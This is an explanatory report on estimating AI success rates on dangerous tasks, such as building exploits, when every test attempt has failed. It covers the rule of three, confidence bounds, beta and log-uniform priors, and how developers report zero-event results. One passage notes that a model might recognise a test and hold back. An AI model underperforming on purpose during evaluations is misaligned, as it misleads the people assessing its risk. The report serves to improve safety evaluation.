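# Estimating near-zero AI success rates on tasks where no attempt has yet succeeded

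## What a record of no successes leaves unknown

Before releasing an AI system, developers and government institutes test it on dangerous or very hard tasks, such as writing a working attack on well-defended software. Often every attempt fails. Users may later make far more attempts than the testers did, so the risk depends on success rates too low for the test to detect. Estimating near-zero success rates means using the failures and other evidence about the task to work out how likely a success is when nobody has yet seen one.

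Typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Tests of long tasks use even fewer attempts. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute gave each model roughly 5 to 15 attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. Earlier models had failed to finish the attack, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

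Companies lean on such results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test meant "to rule out" the Critical level of hacking ability, the top tier of the company's risk framework. OpenAI set the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find and exploit flaws in widely used, hardened software. It produced no functional critical-severity exploit in any of the projects in their standard configurations, and OpenAI counted this as evidence against a Critical rating. (OpenAI extended the verdict to GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, two smaller models released alongside Sol. Two months later GPT-6 Astra did reach the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).)

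From here on, this report uses a simpler, invented example. An evaluator runs an AI system 50 times on one dangerous task, and all 50 attempts fail. After release, people who want the task done could make 10,000 attempts. How likely is it that at least one of them succeeds?

### From one attempt to ten thousand

An attempt is one run of the system on the task, ending in success or failure. The success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds under stated conditions. The evaluator makes n test attempts, here 50, and a zero-success record means that all of them failed. The attempt budget, B, is the number of attempts that users or attackers could make after the test, here 10,000. For a dangerous task, one success may be enough to do the harm, so the quantity that matters is the campaign success probability, which is the chance of at least one success within B attempts.

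The formula is easiest to reach through the failures. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and all B fail with probability (1 − p)^B. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

campaign success probability = 1 − (1 − p)^B.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so the formula becomes roughly 1 − exp(−pB), which depends only on the product pB. A success is nearly certain when pB is well above 1. The chance is about 63% when pB equals 1, and about pB when pB is far below 1.

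Here is the running example for four values of p:

| Success probability p | Chance of 50 straight failures | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 (1 in 1,000) | 0.951 | nearly 1 |
| 10^-4 (1 in 10,000) | 0.995 | 0.63 |
| 10^-6 (1 in a million) | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| 10^-8 (1 in 100 million) | nearly 1 | 0.0001 |

The middle column barely changes from top to bottom, and the evaluator should expect fifty failures under any of the four values. The risk in the right-hand column falls ten-thousandfold, from near certainty to a remote chance.

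A run of 50 failures is evidence against high success rates. If the success rate p were 0.1, the chance of such a run would be only about 0.5%, so the evaluator can set that value aside. The usual 95% upper bound after n failures is about 3/n, or 6% here. But the record does little to distinguish between much smaller values of p. The likelihood, which is the chance of the observed data as a function of p, is (1 − p)^n for a record with no successes, or about 1 − np when np is small. Once p is well below 1/n (0.02 in this example), the likelihood is just under 1 and barely changes as p falls further.

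Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how quickly the evidence from a clean result on a 520-prompt benchmark weakens when comparing a harm rate with half that rate, as both get smaller. A clean result is only 0.07 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 200, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence for either rate. The ratio is 0.77 for 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000, and Kaur's formula gives 0.997 for 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 200,000.

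Running more attempts can help measure a very low success rate when each attempt takes little time and compute. OpenAI replayed past conversations through GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the outputs automatically, and estimated before release that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy, a success probability near 10^-4. But OpenAI's exploit tests involved research campaigns lasting several days, and nobody repeats those 100,000 times. Even if an evaluator could run 10,000 attempts, there would be a 37% chance that all of them failed if the success probability were 10^-4. To distinguish 10^-4 from 10^-8 with any confidence, the evaluator would need a test longer than the campaign it is supposed to forecast.

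### Prior, posterior and tail

We can't choose among the small values of p using the failures alone, so we also need a prior, which is the probability distribution that someone gives to p before seeing the test results. The posterior is the distribution after taking those results into account. To get the posterior, we multiply the prior weight on each value of p by the likelihood of the results at that value, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

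Suppose the evaluator starts by treating the four values in the table as equally likely, at 25% each. After 50 failures the weights are 24.1%, 25.2%, 25.3% and 25.3%, and the weighted average probability of campaign success has fallen from 41% to 40%. A colleague who starts with 97% on the lowest value and 1% on each of the others gets 1.6% after the same 50 failures. Both have updated correctly, and the 25-fold difference between their answers comes from their starting weights.

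This kind of disagreement fades with enough data. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture on estimating the risk of reactor accidents, explains that large amounts of data pull people's probabilities towards the evidence, while small amounts leave large uncertainties. Its figures for emergency diesel generators come from 75,452 trials with 214 failures, which is far more data than a record of 50 attempts with no successes.

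The two colleagues still disagree about the tail, meaning the success probabilities too small to produce a success in n test attempts and how belief is spread over them. (When the question concerns many tasks, the spread is of tasks instead of belief.) With 50 test attempts, the tail lies below about 0.02. This is a small part of the interval from 0 to 1, but on a logarithmic scale it extends without limit, through 10^-3, 10^-4, 10^-5 and so on. Each tenfold drop in the success probability cuts the risk of a success in 10,000 attempts by up to a factor of ten.

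### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation that remains even when p is known exactly, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing p or the right model of it. Better evidence could reduce epistemic uncertainty. The nuclear regulator's lecture gives the example of a safety relief valve. Uncertainty about how many times the valve will operate before failing is aleatory, while uncertainty about its failure rate is epistemic.

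In the running example, suppose the evaluator knew that p was exactly 10^-4. A campaign of 10,000 attempts would then have a 63% chance of at least one success, and whether a particular campaign succeeded would still be a matter of luck, which is the aleatory part of the uncertainty. More data can sharpen an estimated distribution, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes, but this variability remains. Not knowing whether p is 10^-4 or 10^-8 is the epistemic part, which the 50 failures have barely reduced.

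A single percentage can hide whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from not knowing p. The evaluator with equal prior weights put the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts at 40%, and so would someone who knew for certain that p was about 5 × 10^-5. But the two would expect different results if ten separate groups each made 10,000 attempts. If p is known, about four of the ten groups should succeed. Under the evaluator's mixed belief, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that all ten succeed, a one-in-four chance that about six do, and an even chance that p is so low that probably none will. The evaluator's 40% therefore reflects uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous, rather than a steady hazard of known size.

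The correct way to combine the two kinds is to compute the campaign success probability at each value of p and then average the results over the belief about p. Averaging p first and putting the result into the formula overstates the probability. In the example, the average p after the test is about 2.7 × 10^-4, which would give a campaign success probability of 93% instead of 40%. This happens because the highest value of p dominates the average, even though the evaluator gives it less than a quarter of the weight.

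The line between chance and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model an analyst chooses. The regulator's lecture gives the example of cracks in welds. Local conditions such as copper content vary by chance if the weld is picked at random, but for a particular weld they are facts that an inspector could in principle find out. Similarly, if each attempt in an AI test uses a randomly chosen prompt, the differences between prompts count as chance, but they become epistemic once someone asks which prompts work. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) also distinguishes "deep uncertainty", meaning epistemic uncertainty that people have little prospect of agreeing how to quantify. Beliefs about the tail can easily fall into this category.

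### One task or a set of tasks

So far we have considered how likely an AI is to solve one given task. Much of the research instead estimates what share of a set of tasks it will solve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both. For one task with k attempts, it uses the campaign formula with k in place of B. For a set of tasks, it averages that result over the tasks, which gives pass@k, the expected fraction solved at least once in k attempts each.

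The expected share of tasks solved doesn't determine the chance of solving any particular task. Take 100 tasks and 10,000 attempts at each, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If every task has p = 10^-4, the expected share solved is 63%, and each task has a 63% chance of being solved. If instead 63 tasks have p = 10^-3 and 37 have p = 10^-8, the expected share is again 63%, but the first group will almost certainly be solved and the second almost certainly won't. An evaluator who cares about one particular attack and knows only the 63% can't tell which group it belongs to. Similarly, a record of no successes on one task supports no conclusion about a whole class of attacks unless there is some reason to think the task is typical of them.

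Kazdan and colleagues used data from a far larger test than the running example, with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, but still could not directly measure success probabilities below 10^-4.

### What the simple model takes for granted

The campaign formula holds if p stays fixed, attempts are independent and the scoring is reliable. Real campaigns can violate all of these conditions.

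Kaur points out that the measured success rate depends on the model and also on elicitation (the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do), the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling procedure. Changing any of these can change the measured rate even if the model stays the same, and an attacker may have better elicitation than the evaluator had. Attackers can also learn from earlier attempts, for example by repairing code after seeing an error message. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods. Where they work, p rises during the campaign, and using its starting value in the formula gives too low an answer.

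Dependence between attempts can lower or raise the chance that a campaign succeeds. Suppose that one campaign in 10,000 has the right set-up, and that every attempt in such a campaign succeeds while every attempt in the others fails. An attempt from a fresh campaign has p = 10^-4, as before. But a campaign of 10,000 attempts also succeeds with probability 0.0001, rather than the 0.63 expected if attempts were independent, because the other 9,999 attempts add nothing. Fifty test attempts sharing one set-up would likewise amount to a single draw. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which dependence raises the chance of success. A task has two steps, and the system keeps its progress after the first. Two attempts complete the task 1 time in 10,000 if each step succeeds independently 1 time in 100, but 1 time in 100 if a hidden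 factor makes both steps succeed or fail together.

Reliable scoring is hard because someone has to decide what counts as a success. In ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6, an attempt succeeds only if the model retrieves a hidden string and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. Partial progress earns nothing. A scorer that misses half of all real successes halves the measured success rate, which is a small error compared with the ten-thousandfold range in the table. False alarms do more damage. If the scorer wrongly reports a success once in 1,000 attempts, a run of 10,000 will produce about ten false successes, while a true p of 10^-6 would produce a real one in only about one of every hundred such runs. To keep their statistical guarantee valid despite a judge's mistakes, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the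 Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, let a cheap automatic judge replace only some of the true labels.

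## The rule of three and what it says about many attempts

After 50 failures, the evaluator in the running example can dismiss a success probability of 10% but has learned almost nothing about whether it could be 0.01%. The usual 95% upper bound lies between these two values. It is the largest success probability p for which n failures in a row would still have at least a 5% chance of happening. By convention, a chance below 5% is too small to accept as bad luck.

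To find the cut-off, we set the chance of n straight failures equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last line is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate when no attempt has succeeded. Taking logarithms of the first line gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n, which is the rule of three.

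| Test attempts, all failures (n) | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.300 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.00300 |

The approximation is always too high, by a third at n = 5. This matters for long AI tests such as the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which some models attempted as few as five times. Even the exact figure is a weak bound at n = 5, since five failures are compatible with a system that succeeds almost half the time.

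For other confidence levels, we replace 0.05 with α, the chance of error we are willing to accept, and the approximate bound becomes ln(1/α)/n. This gives 4.6/n for 99% confidence and 6.9/n for 99.9%.

Some reports use a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit, so the upper limit uses α = 0.025 and comes to about 3.7/n. With no successes the lower limit is zero anyway, but the analyst chose the split before seeing the data and has to keep to it. After 50 failures the two-sided upper limit is 7.1%, against 5.8% for the one-sided bound. Authors sometimes confuse the two. A hospital study, *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, labels 3/n a two-sided 95% bound, which understates the two-sided limit by about a fifth.

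### A rule from medicine

Doctors often have to judge a treatment that has not yet harmed anyone. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, traces discussion of the rule of three in medical journals back to 1975. The usual reference is a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

Their example, retold by Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. An old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents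 were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The bound would fall to the old agent's rate only after about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

Surgeons had a similar problem in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some hospitals reported no serious complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied the rule of three to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. Given these bounds, they thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on a single series.

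### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that, over many tests, the method gives a wrong bound less than 5% of the time, whatever the true success rate p is. Suppose many evaluators each make 50 attempts and report a bound of 5.8% whenever all 50 fail. That bound is correct if p is below 5.8%. If p is higher, an evaluator reports a wrong bound only when all 50 attempts fail, which happens less than 5% of the time.

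The value of p that best fits a record with no successes is zero, and the fit worsens as p increases. The bound, 3/n, marks the point where the fit becomes unacceptably poor, but people often treat it as an estimate and conclude that p is probably near 3/n. Drug regulators come close to doing this when they have companies use 3/n to assign a frequency category to side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* acknowledges that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

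Observing 50 failures in 50 attempts does not imply a 95% probability that p is below 5.8%. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 AI systems with 50 attempts each, and p is 0.07 for 990 of them and practically zero for the other 10. About 26 of the 990 will fail every attempt by luck, and so will all 10 of the others. The laboratory will report a wrong bound for about 26 of the 1,000 systems, or 2.6%, which is within the 5% error rate the method allows. But only about 36 systems will have no successes, and the bound will be wrong for 26 of those, or 72%.

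The 5% error rate applies to all tests, including those that produced successes, so it can't be applied to only the tests with no successes. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* makes this mistake when it describes the rule as holding for 95 out of every 100 studies that had no cases. Giving a probability that p lies below the bound requires a prior. A prior that treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives almost the same bound, 3/(n + 1), but Winkler and colleagues show that other common priors give very different ones.

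The true success rate can also exceed the bound, although Eypasch and colleagues call the bound the "maximum risk". A system with p = 0.08 would fail 50 times in a row about 1.5% of the time.

### From the bound to a campaign

The campaign success probability, 1 − (1 − p)^B, rises with p. An upper bound on p therefore gives an upper bound on campaign success, with the same confidence. At the exact bound, 1 − p equals 0.05^(1/n), and raising this to the power B gives

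upper bound on campaign success = 1 − 0.05^(B/n).

With 50 failures in the test, the results are:

| Attempt budget (B) | Upper bound on campaign success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.75% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% |

The upper bound on the campaign's chance of success reaches 95% as soon as the campaign has as many attempts as the test, however many that is. We chose the cut-off as the p at which n attempts all fail with probability 5%, so at that p another n attempts produce at least one success with probability 95%. At 10,000 attempts the bound is a decimal point followed by 260 nines, so the evaluator can't use it to exclude any outcome. The campaign may still be very unlikely to succeed, because a p of 10^-8 fits the 50 failures at least as well and would give a campaign success probability of 0.0001.

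How many failures would be enough? Suppose the evaluator wants the upper bound on campaign success to be no higher than ε. Setting 1 − α^(B/n) equal to ε and solving for n gives

n = B ln(1/α) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For small ε the denominator is close to ε, so n is about B ln(1/α)/ε. At 95% confidence this is 3B/ε. For a budget of 10,000 attempts, the exact formula gives:

| Highest acceptable bound on campaign success (ε) | Failures needed, with no success |
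|---|---|
| 50% | 43,000 |
| 10% | 284,000 |
| 1% | 2.98 million |
| 0.1% | 29.9 million |

To show that the risk is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 failed attempts for every attempt that the attackers might make. For 10,000 attacker attempts, that means 3 million failures, which would keep 1,000 machines busy for about eight years if each attempt takes a day. Accepting lower confidence helps little, since even at 50% confidence the evaluator would need 690,000 failures. The 50 failures in the running example can't show that the risk from even one further attempt is below 1%, which would take 299 failures. Testing the steps of a task separately takes fewer attempts, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining the bounds for each step makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies.

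This assumes that the campaign's attempts resemble the test attempts. If dangerous behaviour appears only with a kind of prompt that is rare in the test but common in use, even a very long series of tests without that behaviour puts no limit on its rate in use. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the collections were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the collections match what attackers would write.

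### Kaur's detection boundary

If running millions of attempts isn't feasible, a shorter record with no successes might still be some evidence of safety, but Kaur argues that it can't be informative below a certain success rate, and gives a formula for that rate. In this argument, the success rate p is the rate at which a model produces harmful outputs.

As before, Kaur compares a worse hypothesis, in which the rate is p, with a better one in which it is only rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n under the worse hypothesis and (1 − rp)^n under the better one. Seeing them therefore multiplies the odds on the worse hypothesis by [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n, or roughly exp(−np(1 − r)). Kaur counts the result as informative if this factor is no higher than some threshold τ. If N is the largest number of attempts that anyone can afford, the lowest rate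 at which a clean result can be informative is about

p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 attempts, and with r and τ both set to one half, p_min is about 1.4 × 10^-5. Below that rate, even 100,000 failures in a row can't halve the odds on the worse hypothesis. With the 50 attempts of the running example, p_min is about 2.7%.

The mathematics, which Kaur calls elementary, is correct. By the same formula, more common harms require fewer clean results. At a rate of 1%, 458 are enough to cut the odds tenfold. How widely the impossibility result applies depends on its assumptions.

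Choosing an easier test than comparing a rate with half that rate makes little difference. If the better hypothesis is that the model never succeeds, r is zero and the boundary only halves, to about 7 × 10^-6.

A more important assumption is that even a dangerous system would rarely succeed. Suppose an evaluator gives even odds that a system either has a certain skill and would succeed 1 time in 10, or lacks it and would succeed 1 time in a million. Fifty failures cut the odds that it has the skill by a factor of almost 200, and the probability of a success in 10,000 attempts drops from about 50% to 1.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a rate of 1 in 10 is well above the boundary. But a short run of failures can be strong evidence of safety for someone who has good reason to expect a dangerous model to succeed often. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons-related harm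 falls below the boundary, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured.

The threshold also depends on a judgment from outside the test. Kaur derives τ from the odds before testing and from how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who considers the unsafe release 100 times worse and starts at even odds needs τ = 0.01. That takes 9,204 clean results at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. A regulator who weighs the two outcomes the same way but starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 would accept release without any test.

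The theorem applies to attempts that are approximately independent and have the same success rate. Test prompts often come in families built from one template, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts in the same family. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction treats 520 prompts as equivalent to only about 153 independent ones. This correlation makes a run with no successes more likely, which raises the upper bound on the success rate.

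A more skilful search could lower the estimated odds that a model is dangerous. Kaur considers a testing campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failure of that campaign cuts the odds of danger ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, even five failures would be weaker evidence than one failure of the original campaign. To learn the 90% figure, an evaluator has to try the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports such a number. The figure would also be too optimistic if a model recognised the test and held back.

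So the impossibility holds for repeated sampling at a fixed low rate and under a fixed budget. Kaur says it would be overturned in practice by finding an adaptive testing method that needs resources growing more slowly than 1/p as the success rate p falls.

### How developers report zeros

Readers can turn a reported zero into a bound only if they know how many attempts there were and what counted as an attempt. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had no critical-severity success in the exploit tests. The upper bound on its average success probability per campaign would be 26% if that result came from 10 independent research campaigns, and 0.3% if it came from 1,000.

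What counts as one attempt can matter just as much. During one such campaign, a model may run thousands of commands, each building on the results of the last. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is a single attempt, and that only a fresh start with no shared state counts as another. With 10 campaigns of 1,000 commands each, counting commands instead of campaigns would lower the reported bound from 26% to 0.03%.

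Sometimes the number of attempts is missing. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes an OpenAI technical report's statement that 198 of the 898 tasks in one evaluation have never been answered correctly by any model, and notes that OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. After five failures on a task, the 95% upper bound on its success probability would be 45%, while after 1,000 it would be below 0.3%. The 198 tasks are also selected only for having no observed success, which raises the same problem as the 36 clean records among 1,000 systems. A 95% bound allows for errors on about 45 of the 898 tasks, and if all 45 were unsolved tasks, the bound would be wrong for 23% of the 198.

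OpenAI's older system card for GPT-4o did report the number of attempts. With 10 attempts at each task, the model solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges, 0% of college-level ones and 1% of professional-level ones. For any single college-level task, 10 failures give an upper bound of 26% on the success rate. The model also solved some professional-level tasks, which is another reason not to conclude from the 0% that college-level tasks were beyond it.

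A developer can also publish both numbers and still leave the unit unclear. Kaur examines the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the one that matters for release because users receive responses. If no response had been harmful, the upper bound would have been 0.9% counting prompts and 0.18% counting responses. The smaller figure would be justified only if the five responses to each prompt were independent, and Anthropic's description of one prompt, where about half of the responses went wrong, suggests that they were not.

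Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine described how much the trials depended on one another.

Developers sometimes add a warning in words. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's section on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), adding a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. "Failure" here means misbehaviour by the model, so this too is a record of zero events. The caution is correct, but a reader would need the number of independent trials in each setting to know how much reliability the record supports.

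*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on automated evaluation, found no false alarms in 20 components and reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below a tolerance of 20% fixed beforehand. Dividing the same data more finely gives 0 out of 54 and an upper limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only and bases its safety verdict on the 20 components.

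## How the choice of prior sets the estimate

If we use only the confidence bound, 50 failures are compatible with almost any outcome of a 10,000-attempt campaign. To get a single probability for the campaign, we need a prior. Statisticians have several standard priors for this situation, and in the running example they give probabilities from 2% to 99.5%.

### Updating a beta distribution

Many of the usual priors belong to one family, the beta distributions. Beta(a, b) gives each value of p between 0 and 1 a density proportional to

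p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1).

The number a sets the prior's shape near p = 0, and b sets it near p = 1. We call a the tail exponent. The smaller a is, the more weight lies near zero.

To update on n failures, we multiply the density by their likelihood, (1 − p)^n, which gives

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b+n−1).

After n failures and no successes, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. The posterior mean, a/(a + b + n), is also the probability that the next attempt succeeds.

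Winkler and colleagues, like many others, treat a beta prior as imaginary data with *a* successes in *a* + *b* attempts. If all *n* real attempts fail, the estimated success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), and the numerator comes entirely from the imaginary successes.

### Three uninformative priors

People who want to keep their own opinions out of the calculation often use a prior described as uninformative. Three such priors are common, each with a different justification.

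The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, or 1 in 52 for the running example. This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. The prior makes very small values of p unlikely, with 90% of its weight above 0.1 and only 0.01% below 10^-4. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a proposal for evaluating language models, equates the uniform prior with "no prior knowledge", but someone equally ignorant about the logarithm of p, or about p², would choose a different distribution.

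The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that gave equivalent answers whichever scale people used. His prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well an observation is expected to distinguish p from nearby values. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) gives the Fisher information for a single attempt as 1/(p(1 − p)). Its square root is p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2), so the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5).

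Beta(0, 0) contains no imaginary data, so the estimate equals the observed success rate. It is also uniform in the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). But it is improper: its total weight is infinite. A test with both successes and failures turns it into an ordinary distribution, but if every attempt fails, the weight near p = 0 remains infinite. Letting a shrink towards zero makes a campaign of any length look safe.

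*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) reports that, of the usual uninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to the economist Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three, 3/n. An evaluator who trusts the uniform prior because it reproduces this rule is therefore relying on its agreement with one convention among several.

### From the prior to a campaign

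The chance that a whole campaign fails can be built up one attempt at a time. After n failures, the next attempt fails with probability (b + n)/(a + b + n), or 1 − a/(a + b + n). If it does fail, we have n + 1 failures and can apply the same formula again. Multiplying the results for all B attempts gives the exact chance of no success:

[(b + n)/(a + b + n)] × [(b + n + 1)/(a + b + n + 1)] × … × [(b + n + B − 1)/(a + b + n + B − 1)].

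*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses this product to estimate a language model's chance of solving a maths problem in a given number of further attempts, with a prior fitted to 57 problems.

A simpler form is available when a and b are small compared with n. Each factor is then close to exp(−a/(n + j)), where j counts the failures so far in the campaign. Multiplying the factors adds up the terms 1/n + 1/(n + 1) + …, whose sum is about ln((n + B)/n). So

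chance of no success in B further attempts ≈ (n/(n + B))^a.

The parameter b has dropped out, leaving only the tail exponent and the sizes of the test and the campaign. With n = 50 and B = 10,000, n/(n + B) is 1/201. The table gives exact results for two of the priors above and for a third with much more weight near zero.

| Prior | Weight below p = 10^-4 before the test | 95% upper bound on p after 50 failures | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Campaign success probability |
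|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.01% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 99.5% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.64% | 3.75% | 0.98% | 93% |
| Beta(0.05, 1) | 63% | 0.5% | 0.10% | 23% |

The uniform prior makes the campaign look almost certain to succeed because it gives almost no probability to the values of p at which a campaign fails. It gives a 0.01% probability that p is below 10^-4, and fifty failures raise that to only 0.5%.

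The tail exponent a also determines how quickly the risk grows with the length of the campaign. Each tenfold increase in B multiplies the chance of no success by about 10^(−a). Under the uniform prior (a = 1), that chance falls tenfold each time. With a = 0.05 it falls by only 11%, so the chance of at least one success rises from 23% at 10,000 attempts to 32% at 100,000 and 39% at a million.

One way to check a prior is to calculate how probable it made the test result. Under the uniform prior, the chance of 50 straight failures was 1 in 51, so someone who held that prior should have been very surprised. Under Beta(0.05, 1), the chance was 80%. An evaluator who expected the model to fail every time didn't hold the uniform prior, even if they used it in the analysis. A prior can pass this check and still be wrong, because many priors with very different tails make 50 failures likely.

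### Equal weight on every power of ten

Someone with no idea of the size of p might prefer to give the range from 10^-3 to 10^-2 the same weight as the range from 10^-9 to 10^-8. This is a log-uniform prior, with a density proportional to 1/p. Near zero it has the same shape as Beta(0, 0). It needs a positive lower limit on p to keep the total weight finite.

The result depends heavily on the floor. In the running example, the campaign success probability is 57% with a floor of 10^-6, 23% with a floor of 10^-12 and 8% with a floor of 10^-30.

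Counting in powers of ten shows why. A floor of 10^-6 spreads the prior over six powers of ten. The 50 failures rule out the equivalent of about the top two, leaving four. The campaign would produce a success if the true rate were in the equivalent of the top 2.3 of those four, which gives a probability of 2.3/4, or 57%. A floor of 10^-30 leaves 28 powers of ten after the test, and the campaign would still produce a success in only the top 2.3. Each time the evaluator lowers the floor by another power of ten, the system looks safer without any new evidence about it.

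A floor on the probability sometimes has a physical reason. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assume that a self-driving car's chance of a fatal event in any one mile can't be below 10^-15, because a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. Such a reason is much harder to find for an AI system's success rate on a task it has never completed.

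We can't use the failures to choose the right floor either, because they are almost equally likely under any very small value of p. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*. If two hypotheses both imply the evidence, Bayes' rule raises the probability of both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the prior, a result the philosopher Karl Popper called "shattering". In their example, one hypothesis is that all swans are white and the other is that all swans are black except in Raleigh. White swans seen in Raleigh favour neither hypothesis, however many there are.

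A Bayesian can reply that the evidence doesn't separate the two hypotheses, so a method should leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Martin and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods give reasonable answers in most applications, but they propose working with degrees of possibility instead of probabilities, so that a hypothesis gains no positive belief merely by being compatible with the data. This keeps an evaluator from treating 50 failures as support for a tiny p, but it doesn't supply the missing information about the tail.

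### Can the success probability be exactly zero?

None of the priors so far gives any weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) describes the same difficulty in Laplace's sunrise problem. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the sun will rise every day forever stays at zero after any number of sunrises. To remedy this, Jeffreys put half the prior weight on the universal law and spread the other half uniformly.

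Applied to the running example, this puts 50% of the prior on p = 0 and 50% on a uniform distribution. The probability of 50 straight failures is 1/51 under the uniform distribution and 1 if p = 0. After the test, p = 0 therefore has a probability of 51/52, or 98%, and the campaign success probability is 1.9%. Costa objects that the size of the point mass is arbitrary and can't be learned from the data. Reducing the point mass from 50% to 1% raises the campaign success probability after the same failures from 1.9% to 66%.

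Whether an AI system can have p = 0 depends partly on how it produces its output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities. The standard formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero. So if at least one possible output would complete the task, and the sampler can draw every token, p is above zero.

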